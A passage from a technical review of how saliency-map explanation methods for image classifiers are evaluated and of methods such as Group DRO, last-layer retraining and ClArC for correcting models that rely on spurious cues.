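Comparisons between methods can also be unfair because Grad-CAM explains one chosen class, whereas a plain attention map is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged the Grad-CAM maps over all classes, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than the 0.407 for attention in the last layer. Much of Grad-CAM's lead therefore came from being given a class to explain. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) points out that a good deletion score does not show that a heatmap separates two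 similar classes. For the photograph that CLIP labelled "water snake" instead of "grass snake", a heatmap of the snake could score well on deletion and still miss the pond that changed the answer.

It is also often unclear whether a heatmap should show all the evidence or only enough to produce the answer. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) says researchers often overlook this distinction. Suppose the mane and the tag are each sufficient, and a heatmap marks only the mane. If the tester removes the most important regions first, the tag keeps the probability high and the heatmap scores badly. The same heatmap scores well if the tester removes the least important regions first, because the mane stays in the image until last and keeps the probability high throughout.

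Some recent studies therefore remove patches in both orders. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) subtracts the area for removing the most important patches first from the area for removing the least important first. In the invented example, heatmap A would score 0.715 − 0.225 = 0.49 with clean removal and 0.185 − 0.165 = 0.02 with black fill. The subtraction makes the damage from the black fill obvious but does not repair it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred fills, which reduces the influence of any one fill but can hide differences between their results.

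### Scores that a bad heatmap can earn

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM that can outperform leading methods on existing metrics. This could happen when a test keeps only the area that the heatmap marks, because a heatmap that marks nearly the whole picture removes almost nothing.

A method can also score well because it was optimised for the test or closely resembles it. *Metric-Guided Synthesis of Class Activation Mapping* (2025) builds heatmaps by optimising the evaluation metrics directly, so a high score on those metrics is no longer independent evidence. Occlusion has a similar advantage when the deletion test uses the same fill colour, because the test nearly repeats the method. *Concept Regions Matter* partly avoids this problem because its method hides clusters of patches inside the transformer, while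 its deletion test replaces pixels with random noise, about 0.5% of the image at a time. In that test, the area under CLIP's accuracy curve on ImageNet was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for the best competing method (lower is better).

Another measure of faithfulness checks whether the shares add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes, methods designed to have this property pass automatically. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, for example, passes for any value of *γ*.

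### Removing pixels and retraining

Retraining allows a network to be tested on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. The tester removes the pixels that the heatmaps rank highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result, and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. If the heatmaps found the important pixels, accuracy should fall further than it does after random removal. Poolpol and colleagues report that Hooker and colleagues proposed this benchmark in 2019 and found that several methods did little better than random rankings.

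The test's weakness is that the new network may use different cues from the original. Suppose the original relied entirely on the tag, and the heatmaps correctly marked it. With the tag gone, the new network learns to recognise the mane and stays accurate, so the heatmaps look useless. The removal can also reveal the class, since blanking out exactly the pixels of a handwritten 7 leaves a hole in the shape of a 7. The test also takes a lot of computation, since comparing five methods at five levels of removal requires 25 training runs, before any repeats.

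A later test called ROAD keeps the original network and replaces the pixels with values meant to look more natural. The 2025 survey shows that ROAD, retraining, deletion and insertion all rank methods differently, and attributes this partly to the metrics. A high or low score on one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of how good a method is.

### Agreement and stability

Auditors may trust a heatmap more if several methods produce it. This is sensible only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Grad-CAM and its variants start from the same coarse feature maps, and any methods that favour the middle of the picture will agree on most photographs. Disagreement is also hard to interpret, because methods define a region's contribution to the output differently.

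Results for one type of network may not apply to another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. For each network, it ranked the methods by how often the pixel they marked as most important was inside a box around the object. The average correlation between the rankings for two networks was only 0.35. Grad-CAM's top pixel was inside the box 98% of the time with ResNet-50 but 55% with one efficient transformer, below the 59% expected from a random pixel.

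This test is easy to pass because the box usually fills much of the picture. On another transformer, Grad-CAM's hottest pixel was always inside the box, but only 51% of the total heat was on the object itself. A more basic problem for an audit is that the test assumes the model uses the object, so a faithful heatmap of a model that relies on the copyright tag should fail it.

Stability tests make small changes to the image and measure how much the heatmap changes. On a standard vision transformer, Nishankar and colleagues found a maximum change of 0.09 for attention rollout, which tracks attention through the layers, and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. But attention rollout's hottest pixel was inside the box only 64% of the time, barely better than chance. A heatmap that was identical for every image would be perfectly stable but useless to an auditor. An unstable heatmap may also be faithful, if the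 small change altered which cues the model used.

### Planting a shortcut

A tester who plants a shortcut in the training data knows roughly what a correct explanation should show. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted shortcuts by adding a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each dataset. On the hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

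The researchers first confirmed that each network relied on its cue. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how many the network then assigned to the cue's class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if more than 85% of the images switched to that class, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and class.

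They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The ideal heatmap for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. The results for tags on hand X-rays were:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying network and ideal heatmap, tagged images | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
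| Normal network and ideal heatmap, tagged images | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Relying and normal networks, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients during the backward pass. All four methods highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's heatmaps were closer to the ideal for the normal network (0.76) than for the network that relied on the tag (0.71). Some of this similarity may come from blank areas that the heatmaps share, so the scores probably overstate how often a person would raise a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

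Guided Backpropagation looks best in the first row, but its heatmaps on untagged images were also very similar for both networks. This suggests that the heatmaps depend heavily on the image, which is the fault that randomising the weights is meant to expose.

The last row represents an auditor who does not know the shortcut and sees only images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps do not reveal the shortcut in this situation, which is almost inevitable because a heatmap cannot highlight a tag that is not in the image. They also tested TCAV, which detected the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, when these were on its list of concepts. When the shortcut was not on the list, the scores for the other concepts did not distinguish the two networks.

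Defenders of these methods can reasonably reply that Spectral Relevance Analysis found the copyright tags without anybody naming them first, because some of the images it examined had tags. The 2022 result applies to an auditor who looks only at clean images, and the remedy is to include pictures from the training set. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even when the shortcut is unknown, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. However, testers need models with known shortcuts to compute such a score, and an auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know its shortcuts.

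Adebayo and colleagues accept that heatmaps can help confirm a suspected cue if it is visible. They advise computing the heatmap on images that contain the cue, for the class that the cue goes with.

### Increasing reliance step by step

A newer kind of test varies how strongly the model relies on the shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tests a method that traces a prediction back to features of the training images. The experiment used a patch that was correlated with the "dog" class in the CIFAR-10 training data, then added it to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, more of the strongest attributions fell inside it, as they should.

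*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of the same name that uses a model linking images and words to find pictures of a concept, such as a smile. The method then covers the patches that show the concept and records how far the class probability falls. Because it needs only the outputs of the model being tested, it works on closed models.

They first compared its scores with the effect of blacking out concepts that people or a segmentation model had outlined. On celebrity portraits, the rank correlation for a ResNet-18 was 0.615, compared with 0.319 for TCAV. But this benchmark covers up concepts in much the same way as Hide and Seek does, and Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity might inflate the result. They therefore added a shortcut test:

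1. Choose a rate between 0% and 100%, in steps of 10 points.
2. Add a block of solid colour, with a different colour for each class, to that share of the training images, and train a new classifier.
3. Subtract the classifier's accuracy on images with blocks at the same rate from its accuracy on clean images. The result becomes more negative as reliance on the block grows.
4. Average the absolute size of the attributions to real concepts, such as blond hair. These should shrink as the block takes over.
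5. Correlate the two series across the eleven rates.

The correlations were:

| Method | Celebrity portraits | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept surrogate, ResNet-18 | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept surrogate, CLIP | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept surrogate, SigLIP | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Concept surrogates are simpler models that imitate the classifier using named concepts. Only Hide and Seek had a strong positive correlation on both datasets, so its scores seem to follow the decline of the real concepts.

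The test does not show that Hide and Seek can find a shortcut, because the coloured block was never one of its concepts. A method could pass by giving smaller scores to everything as the classifier's accuracy on clean images falls. The description is also inconsistent, giving four shortcut rates and a correlation with clean accuracy in one place, and eleven rates and the accuracy gap in another. Hide and Seek can only test concepts it can cover up, which excludes lighting and probably a uniform stain.

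### Explanations made to look harmless

The tests so far assume that nobody is trying to deceive the auditor. Poolpol and colleagues cite two studies showing that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its heatmap. In other experiments, from 2019 and 2020, researchers altered the model instead, so that its explanations changed while its answers on ordinary images stayed nearly the same. In some of them, the explanations made a model that used an objectionable feature appear to rely on a harmless one.

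This is possible because most explanation methods depend on how the model behaves slightly away from real images. Take the small network whose horse logit was 9, with a gradient of 4 for the mane and 5 for the tag. Suppose two neighbouring pixels, *x*₃ and *x*₄, always have the same value in real pictures. Its owner can add a term to the logit:

*z*′ = *z* + 10(*x*₃ − *x*₄)

The new term is zero for every real picture, so the model's answers do not change. But the gradient is now 10 for *x*₃ and −10 for *x*₄. If *x*₃ lies where the horse usually stands and the heatmap shows only positive values, the brightest spot moves from the tag to the horse. With both pixels at 1, gradient times input still adds up to 9, so checking the total would not reveal the manipulation. Occlusion is also misleading, because covering *x*₃ alone lowers the logit by 10.

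Feature visualisations have the same weakness in principle. They are synthetic images optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, and they usually look nothing like photographs. A network could therefore process them through a separate route from the one it uses for photographs, so that the auditor sees a harmless picture that doesn't show what the unit responds to in real images.

The results of realistic image edits are harder to manipulate. Replacing the tag with the grass around it keeps the two pixels equal, so the logit still drops by 5. An auditor with some reason to distrust whoever trained the model should give much more weight to such edits than to heatmaps.

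### Whether explanations help people

A faithful explanation is still of little use if people cannot draw the right conclusion from it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants had a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. The median ratings were:

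| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Shortcut, no warning | Normal, warning | Shortcut, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants without a warning never clearly rejected the model with the shortcut, and that among those with a warning only the TCAV users did. This is right, since a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale. But even without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps or TCAV scores rated the faulty model a point below the normal one, while people with no explanation rated the two the same. Showing influential training images seems only to have made people more cautious about both models.

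Adebayo and colleagues cite several other studies in which practitioners and researchers struggled to use explanations to find shortcuts. They also cite a large 2021 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

These experiments probably apply more to a quick look at an explanation than to a careful audit. In the user study for *DEXTER* (2025), for instance, 100 online workers judged generated images and reports about a classifier's bias, taking about ten minutes on average. An auditor has more time, can compare thousands of heatmaps, and can edit an image to check a suspicion. Few studies test whether explanations help under those conditions.

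### Choosing among the tests

There is still no agreed standard, but work from 2025 and 2026 supports some preferences. For vision transformers, attention masking is better than filling in pixels because it avoids black squares and other unfamiliar content, although a transformer may still behave oddly if it was not trained on incomplete images. The auditor should also compare any deletion score with the score of a random order. Without that comparison, a reader of the MRI results could mistake 0.347 with black fill for a good score, when a random order got 0.355. Rankings transfer poorly between networks, so the auditor should run the test on the audited model or one of the same design.

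Planted cues are the most relevant test for finding shortcuts, because the tester knows what the method should report. An auditor can plant a cue similar to the suspected one in a copy of the training data, then train one model with the planted cue and another without it. On the same images, the explanation method should report the cue for the first model but not for the second. Planting the cue at several rates also shows whether the method can detect weak reliance on the cue or only complete reliance.

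The planted cue should be as faint and spread out as the real one might be. A method that finds a solid block of colour in a fixed position may miss a slight difference in staining, just as the methods that found the hospital tag missed the blurred background.

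## Retraining with reweighted or balanced data

Once an auditor has confirmed that a model relies on a cue, the model's owner can often correct it without an explanation method, by changing how much each training image counts. Suppose 800 of the laboratory's 1,000 slides are for training. Colour matches the diagnosis in two groups of 392 slides each and contradicts it in two groups of 8 each. The simplest corrections are to count each rare slide 49 times or to keep only 8 slides from every group. Either correction stops colour from predicting the diagnosis in the training data, but someone has to label the colour of every slide first.

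### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) adjusts the weights of the groups during training. Sagawa and colleagues developed it for deep networks in the same paper that introduced Waterbirds. Its objective is:

minimise over *θ*: max_g *L*_g(*θ*)

Here *θ* is the network's weights and *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*. Suppose two groups start with equal weight and have losses of 0.2 and 2. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm multiplies their weights by exp(0.02) and exp(0.2), then rescales them to add up to 1. The second group's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54 and keeps rising as long as that group's loss is higher.

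This stops working when the network memorises its training images. Every group's loss is then close to zero, including the worst group's, so there is almost nothing left to minimise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two kinds of regularisation, which limits how closely a network can fit its training data. One was a much stronger penalty on large weights, and the other was stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy on test images was as follows:

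| Regularisation | Waterbirds, standard | Waterbirds, Group DRO | Celebrity portraits, standard | Celebrity portraits, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Under the usual regularisation, Group DRO improves results on Waterbirds but not on the portraits, although Sagawa and colleagues conclude that it brings no improvement. Regularisation alone increases errors in the rare groups. When a network cannot fit every image, standard training leaves most of the errors in these groups because they add little to the average loss.

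Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong weight penalty, Group DRO's accuracy fell by 15.4 points in the smallest Waterbirds group and by 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensate by adding a term that depends on the group's size *n*_g:

minimise over *θ*: max_g [*L*_g(*θ*) + *C*/√*n*_g]

The owner chooses *C* by testing several values. With *C* = 1, the adjustment is 0.35 for a group of 8 slides and 0.05 for a group of 392, so training pushes the small group's loss to about 0.30 below the large group's. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

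After a wider search for good settings, Group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds and 88.9% on the portraits. Training with fixed weights that made every group count equally reached 88.0% and 83.3%, so most of the gain came simply from balancing the groups.

Group DRO needs group labels for every training image and for the validation images used to choose the settings. Each pass through the data takes less than 5% longer than in standard training, but the owner has to train the whole network several times to find good settings. Group DRO also needs some training images from minority groups. When Păduraru and colleagues removed these groups from training, methods of this kind at best matched standard training.

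### Using a model's mistakes as group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) avoids labelling the training images by group. It first trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training images that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on the same data, with each of those images repeated many times. The first model is expected to learn the easy cue and misclassify the images that contradict it.

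On Waterbirds, the first model misclassified 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up only 19.1% of its errors, so it made about 260 errors in total. Waterbirds on water were also overrepresented among the errors, probably because waterbirds are only 23% of the training set. Leaving them out of the repeated images lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each repeated image with a random one from the same group lowered it by only 0.7 points. The method therefore seems to work by changing the balance of groups and classes, not by finding particularly informative images.

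The method still needs group labels for validation. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86.7% when Liu and colleagues used it to choose the settings, but 62.5% when they used average accuracy. Fairly few labels may be enough, since 119 validation images gave 86.9%, though half as many gave 76.0%.

The method requires two training runs for every combination of settings. It typically fails because the first run is the wrong length. If the run is too long, the first model memorises the rare images and makes no errors on them. If it is too short, many of the model's errors are unrelated to the cue. The first model is also likely to misclassify mislabelled images, and the second run then repeats these images with their wrong labels.

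Newer methods reportedly need fewer group labels or make better use of them. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) reports that group labels are unnecessary even for choosing between models, provided the owner can assemble varied validation sets that reflect shifts between groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) weights each image individually and uses group labels only for validation. It reports matching or beating several methods that have group labels for all the training images. Both results come from the methods' developers and need independent testing.

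### Retraining only the last layer

The methods so far retrain the whole network, which may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 in the standard way on a version of Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on ordinary test images but 93.7% when the birds were shown against a plain grey background. A network trained with no minority images scored 38.4% and 94% on the same two tests. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the background often had more influence on their predictions.

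This suggests that the network has often learned the intended features, represented by the activations *a*_k in the logit formula, but gives them the wrong weights *w*_ck. Deep feature reweighting therefore retrains only the last layer, from scratch, on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common.

The Waterbirds network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which might explain why it recognised birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that paired a handwritten digit with a second, harder picture. When the digit always matched the class in training, the networks' worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer could still classify the harder picture accurately for two of the three kinds of picture, but not for photographs of cars and trucks. When the digit matched the class in 99% of training images, a new last layer worked for all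 three.

Kirichenko and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy across methods, taking some figures from earlier papers:

| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | Celebrity portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Standard training on a balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 88.9% |
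| Deep feature reweighting | Validation | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Deep feature reweighting matches Group DRO with far fewer labels, but it also learns from the validation images, which the other methods in the table use only to choose settings. Once the network has processed the images, retraining the last layer on 1.2 million of them takes minutes on one graphics processor, and there is only one setting to tune. Recent comparisons provide less new evidence than they seem to. For example, *SAGE* (2026) reports the same worst-group figures for deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds and the portraits as the 2022 paper, to the decimal, which suggests that nobody reran the method.

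A new last layer cannot always separate the object from the cue. If one unit responds equally to beaks and to waves, changing its weight affects both. The layer can cancel the effect of the waves only if another unit responds to beaks and waves in a different proportion. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, attribute much of this mixing to the step that averages each feature map over all its positions. They worked with pictures that paired a digit with a photograph, swapped each half in turn, and calculated the photograph's share of the total effect on the output. The share was 69.9% after standard training, 81.6% after deep feature reweighting, and 95.2% with their own method, which learns how much weight to give each position. That advantage would probably disappear for a stain colour, which covers the same positions as the cells.

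A model's reliance on texture is also hard to correct by retraining only the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on images with altered textures, and the share of cue-conflict images that it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on images with altered textures raised that share to 81.4%.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated why last-layer retraining had seemed to help even with unbalanced data. They first hypothesised that it benefits from images the network has not already fitted, but their experiments did not support this. Retraining on new images helped when their mix of groups was more even than the training set's, but not when the mix was the same.

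This also explains why balancing the classes can help without any group labels. Only 15% of the portraits show blond people, and about 0.9% show blond men. If half of the portraits showed blond people, the share showing blond men would rise to about 3%.

### Links that hold in every hospital

Because invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict the label equally well in every environment, it needs to know where each image came from, but not which cue is suspicious. A common version, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, minimises:

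Σ_e [*L*_e + *λ* · (d*L*_e/d*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1

Here *L*_e is the average loss in environment *e*, and *w* is a number that multiplies all the logits. The penalty is zero if no rescaling of the logits would lower the loss in any environment.

Suppose stain colour matches the diagnosis on 98% of slides at one hospital and 80% at another. For a model that uses only colour, the best gap between the two logits is ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.9 at the first hospital and ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.4 at the second. No single gap is best at both, so the model incurs a penalty. If cell appearance matches the diagnosis on 95% of slides at both hospitals, a model that uses only the cells can have the best gap, 2.9, at both and incur no penalty.

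The method fails if colour matches the diagnosis equally often in every environment, because colour then looks just as stable as the cells. Memorisation is a problem here too, since the derivative approaches zero in every environment once the network fits all its training images. The method takes about as much computation as standard training, apart from the runs needed to choose *λ*. However, Delzer and Bender cite independent benchmarks of correction methods in which standard training sometimes matched or beat the leading methods, so an owner should always include standard training in the comparison.

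### Separating the diagnosis from the cue

Feature disentanglement tries to keep information about the cue out of the activations that determine the diagnosis. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, tested it with a network that reduces each image to four numbers. One classifier predicts the diagnosis from the first two, *z*₁, and another predicts the cue from the other two, *z*₂. Training minimises:

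½(*L*_diagnosis + *L*_cue) + *λ* · *D*(*z*₁, *z*₂)

*D* measures the statistical dependence between the two parts. One option is distance correlation, which measures whether images that are far apart in *z*₁ also tend to be far apart in *z*₂. Another is mutual information, which requires an additional network to estimate. An adversarial version trains the network so that a classifier cannot predict the cue from the network's activations, which are not split into parts.

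In one test, the presence of fluid around the lungs matched the patient's sex in 95% of the training X-rays. In another, the task was to find drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and the cue was a filter that slightly altered the whole eye scan. The test images reversed the correlations. These are some of the results, with "sex readable" giving the accuracy of a classifier that predicted sex from *z*₁ (or from the shared activations in the adversarial version):

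| Method | AUC, X-rays | AUC, eye scans | Sex readable, X-rays | Minutes, X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

Rebalancing means repeating images from the rare groups. On the X-rays, it did as well as the best disentanglement methods, allowing for the variation of about 0.05 in its AUC between runs. On the eye scans, adding distance correlation raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.98 and made the results much more consistent. Müller and Berens emphasise that disentanglement removed more information about the cue. This is weaker evidence of a better correction, because information about the cue can remain in the model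 without affecting its answer.

Distance correlation probably needs rebalancing because its penalty otherwise conflicts with accuracy. If diagnosis and sex match in 95% of the training images, accurate predictions of the two cannot be independent. But mutual information did well without rebalancing, so the conflict does not always prevent a good result.

A fourth measure, maximum mean discrepancy, gave poor results. Müller and Berens suggest this may be because it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler explanation is that their formula compares the overall distribution of *z*₁ with that of *z*₂. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ were identical, the measure would be about zero, even though each would completely determine the other.

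All the disentanglement methods need a cue label for every training image. They target only the named cue, and the model may switch to another cue. Their benefit was limited when the correlation was moderate. For the eye scans, clear gains appeared only when about 90% or more of the training images followed the correlation.

### Collecting counterexamples

An owner who can label thousands of images by group may do better to collect a few hundred images that break the correlation instead. The best evidence for this comes from a balanced subset of Waterbirds, which has at most 224 of the 4,795 training images because the smallest of the four groups has only 56. Standard training on this subset reached 89.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 74.9% on the full set. Hill and colleagues also found that the balance of the images mattered more than the retraining procedure.

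New images also add information that reweighting cannot. If 8 slides are each counted 49 times, the network still trains on only 8 different slides, which it can memorise. Adding 200 new slides would reduce Group DRO's size adjustment for that group from 0.35 to 0.07. With another 100 for validation, the laboratory could measure accuracy in the group to within about 10 points, far more precisely than with its two current validation slides.

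None of these studies directly compares collecting a few hundred new images with the other corrections, but the methods can be combined. The sensible plan that takes the least effort is probably to collect the images, retrain the last layer on a balanced set that includes them, and retrain the whole network only if that fails.

The new images should all break the correlation but vary in every other way. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* changed the mix of images within the minority group of the celebrity portraits, and the worst-group accuracy of one previously strong method fell by about 34.7%. For the slides, 200 healthy purple samples from a single patient would vary too little. Samples from many patients, stained at both hospitals, would be more varied and would also show whether anything besides colour differs between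 the two laboratories.

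## Correcting the model with explanations and edited activations

Reweighting uses only information about which images contain a cue. An audit often also finds where the cue is in the image, or which direction represents it in the activations, and the model's owner can use either to correct the model more directly. These corrections still require a judgement that the cue is illegitimate, because nothing in the network marks a copyright tag as worse evidence than a mane. Depending on the method, that judgement comes from a person outlining objects, a doctor looking at a cluster of images, or a language model.

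### Penalising attributions outside the object

Right for the Right Reasons, a training method that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced in 2017, penalises a network for being sensitive to pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant. It adds a term to the usual loss:

Loss = *L*_class + *λ* · Σ_i (*A*_i · ∂*P*/∂*x*_i)², with *P* = Σ_k log *p*_k

Here *A*_i is 1 if the person marked pixel *i* and 0 if not, *p*_k is the probability of class *k*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty.

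A network can avoid the penalty while still using a feature marked as irrelevant, as the horse classifier with two inputs shows. Its logit had a gradient of 5 for the tag when both inputs were 1. If we use the logit in place of *P* for simplicity, marking the tag as irrelevant adds a penalty of 25*λ*. Training can remove this penalty by making the network ignore the tag, but it can also do so by changing the tag's contribution from 5*x*₂ to the smaller of 5 and 10*x*₂. The gradient at *x*₂ = 1 is then zero, so the penalty disappears and a gradient heatmap no longer shows the tag, but removing the tag still lowers the logit by 5.

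*Right for the Wrong Reasons* tests whether better-looking heatmaps come with changed behaviour. The study pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and added one of three cues: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole image. The cue matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set kept this correlation, and another assigned the cues at random. The study then trained a ResNet-18 and a pretrained vision transformer with one of four additional terms in the loss:

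- The network must name the clothing when a plain background replaces everything else.
- It must give every class the same probability when a disc covers the clothing.
- It must keep its gradient heatmap inside the outline of the clothing.
- Its gradient heatmap must resemble that outline as closely as possible.

Training on the clothing alone worked best, raising average accuracy on images with random cues by up to 4.8 percentage points. The gains were clearest for the coloured square and for strongly correlated backgrounds, where the networks also relied more on the clothing and less on the cue. The two heatmap terms increased the share of the heatmap on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training the networks to give equal probabilities for images without the clothing rarely helped.

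Heatmaps also improved less for methods that hide parts of the image, such as occlusion, than for gradient-based methods. We would expect this if training had partly worked through the loophole above, making the networks less sensitive to tiny changes in the cue while they still used it. Even the 1.6-point gain may be overstated, because the main text says the researchers chose *λ* from five values by accuracy on the same test images used for the reported results, although an appendix says they used validation images.

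None of the four terms handled the colour cast well. Replacing the background leaves the tint on the clothing, so a network trained on the clothing alone can still learn from the tint.

The results were harder to interpret when the square matched the class in 95% of training images and the researchers combined all four terms. Accuracy on random cues rose, reliance on the square fell, and the heatmaps moved onto the clothing. But the heatmaps became less faithful, as measured by whether removing the highest-ranked pixels changed the answer first. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps moved further towards the clothing than the network's behaviour did. They also point out that a network relying on one coloured square can have a very faithful heatmap, so a fall in faithfulness does not mean that the correction failed.

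In this kind of training, whoever draws the outlines decides which parts of an image the model should use. The judgement is crude because everything outside the object counts as illegitimate, including the keyboard around a space bar, and everything inside counts as legitimate, including a watermark printed across a carton.

### Removing a concept direction

Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), which Anders and colleagues introduced together with their extension of Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), doesn't need outlines. It needs images labelled as having the cue or not, from which it computes a concept direction *v*. The simplest version then edits the activations *a* of every image that passes through the network:

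*a*′ = *a* − ((*a* − *μ*) · *v*) *v*

Here *v* is the cue's direction, scaled to length 1, and *μ* is the average activation of images without the cue. Suppose an image has the activation (3, 5), *v* is (0, 1), and *μ* is (2, 1). The activation exceeds the average by 5 − 1 = 4 along *v*, so the edit subtracts 4 × (0, 1) and leaves (3, 1). Only the second unit changes, to its average value in images without the cue. This projection requires no training. It can handle a colour cast because the cue does not need a location, whereas Evidence Reset needs a mask of the cue for every image.

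The edit gives every image the same value in the second unit, so later layers get no information from that unit. This is harmless only if the unit responds only to the cue. Suppose it responds to the black circle that some microscopes leave around a skin photograph, and also to the dark rim of a melanoma. A melanoma photographed without a circle might have the activation (3, 4). The projection turns this into (3, 1) as well, so later layers receive the activation of a lesion without a dark rim. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) call this "collateral damage" in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*.

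Reactive projection limits the damage by editing activations only for images that meet a condition, such as a high enough value along *v* or a particular predicted class. With a threshold of 4.5 in the example, the image at (3, 5) changes and the melanoma at (3, 4) does not. But a melanoma photographed through the microscope still loses its rim, and any circle that falls below the threshold remains.

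Right-reason ClArC instead fine-tunes the network with a penalty on how much the logit *z* responds to the cue's direction:

Penalty = *λ* · (∇_a *z* · *v*)²

If the melanoma logit is *a*₁ + 2*a*₂, its gradient along (0, 1) is 2 and the penalty is 4*λ*. Training can reduce the weight on *a*₂ and give more weight to other signs of melanoma, whereas projection leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The penalty can also apply to a single class, which helps if a property is a shortcut for one diagnosis and real evidence for another. Another version of ClArC adds the cue's direction to activations instead of removing it, so that the cue no longer predicts the class.

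All of these methods depend on an accurate direction for the cue. Pahde and colleagues recommend using a trained classifier's direction to find images that contain the cue, and the covariance-based direction to edit activations.

### Adding counterfactual images

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the training data with the help of counterfactual explanations:

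1. A generative model looks for a small, realistic change to a training image that switches the classifier's answer.
2. A teacher, either a person or a more reliable model, labels the edited image.
3. The edited image joins the training data with the teacher's label, and the classifier trains again.
4. The process repeats with counterfactuals for the new classifier.

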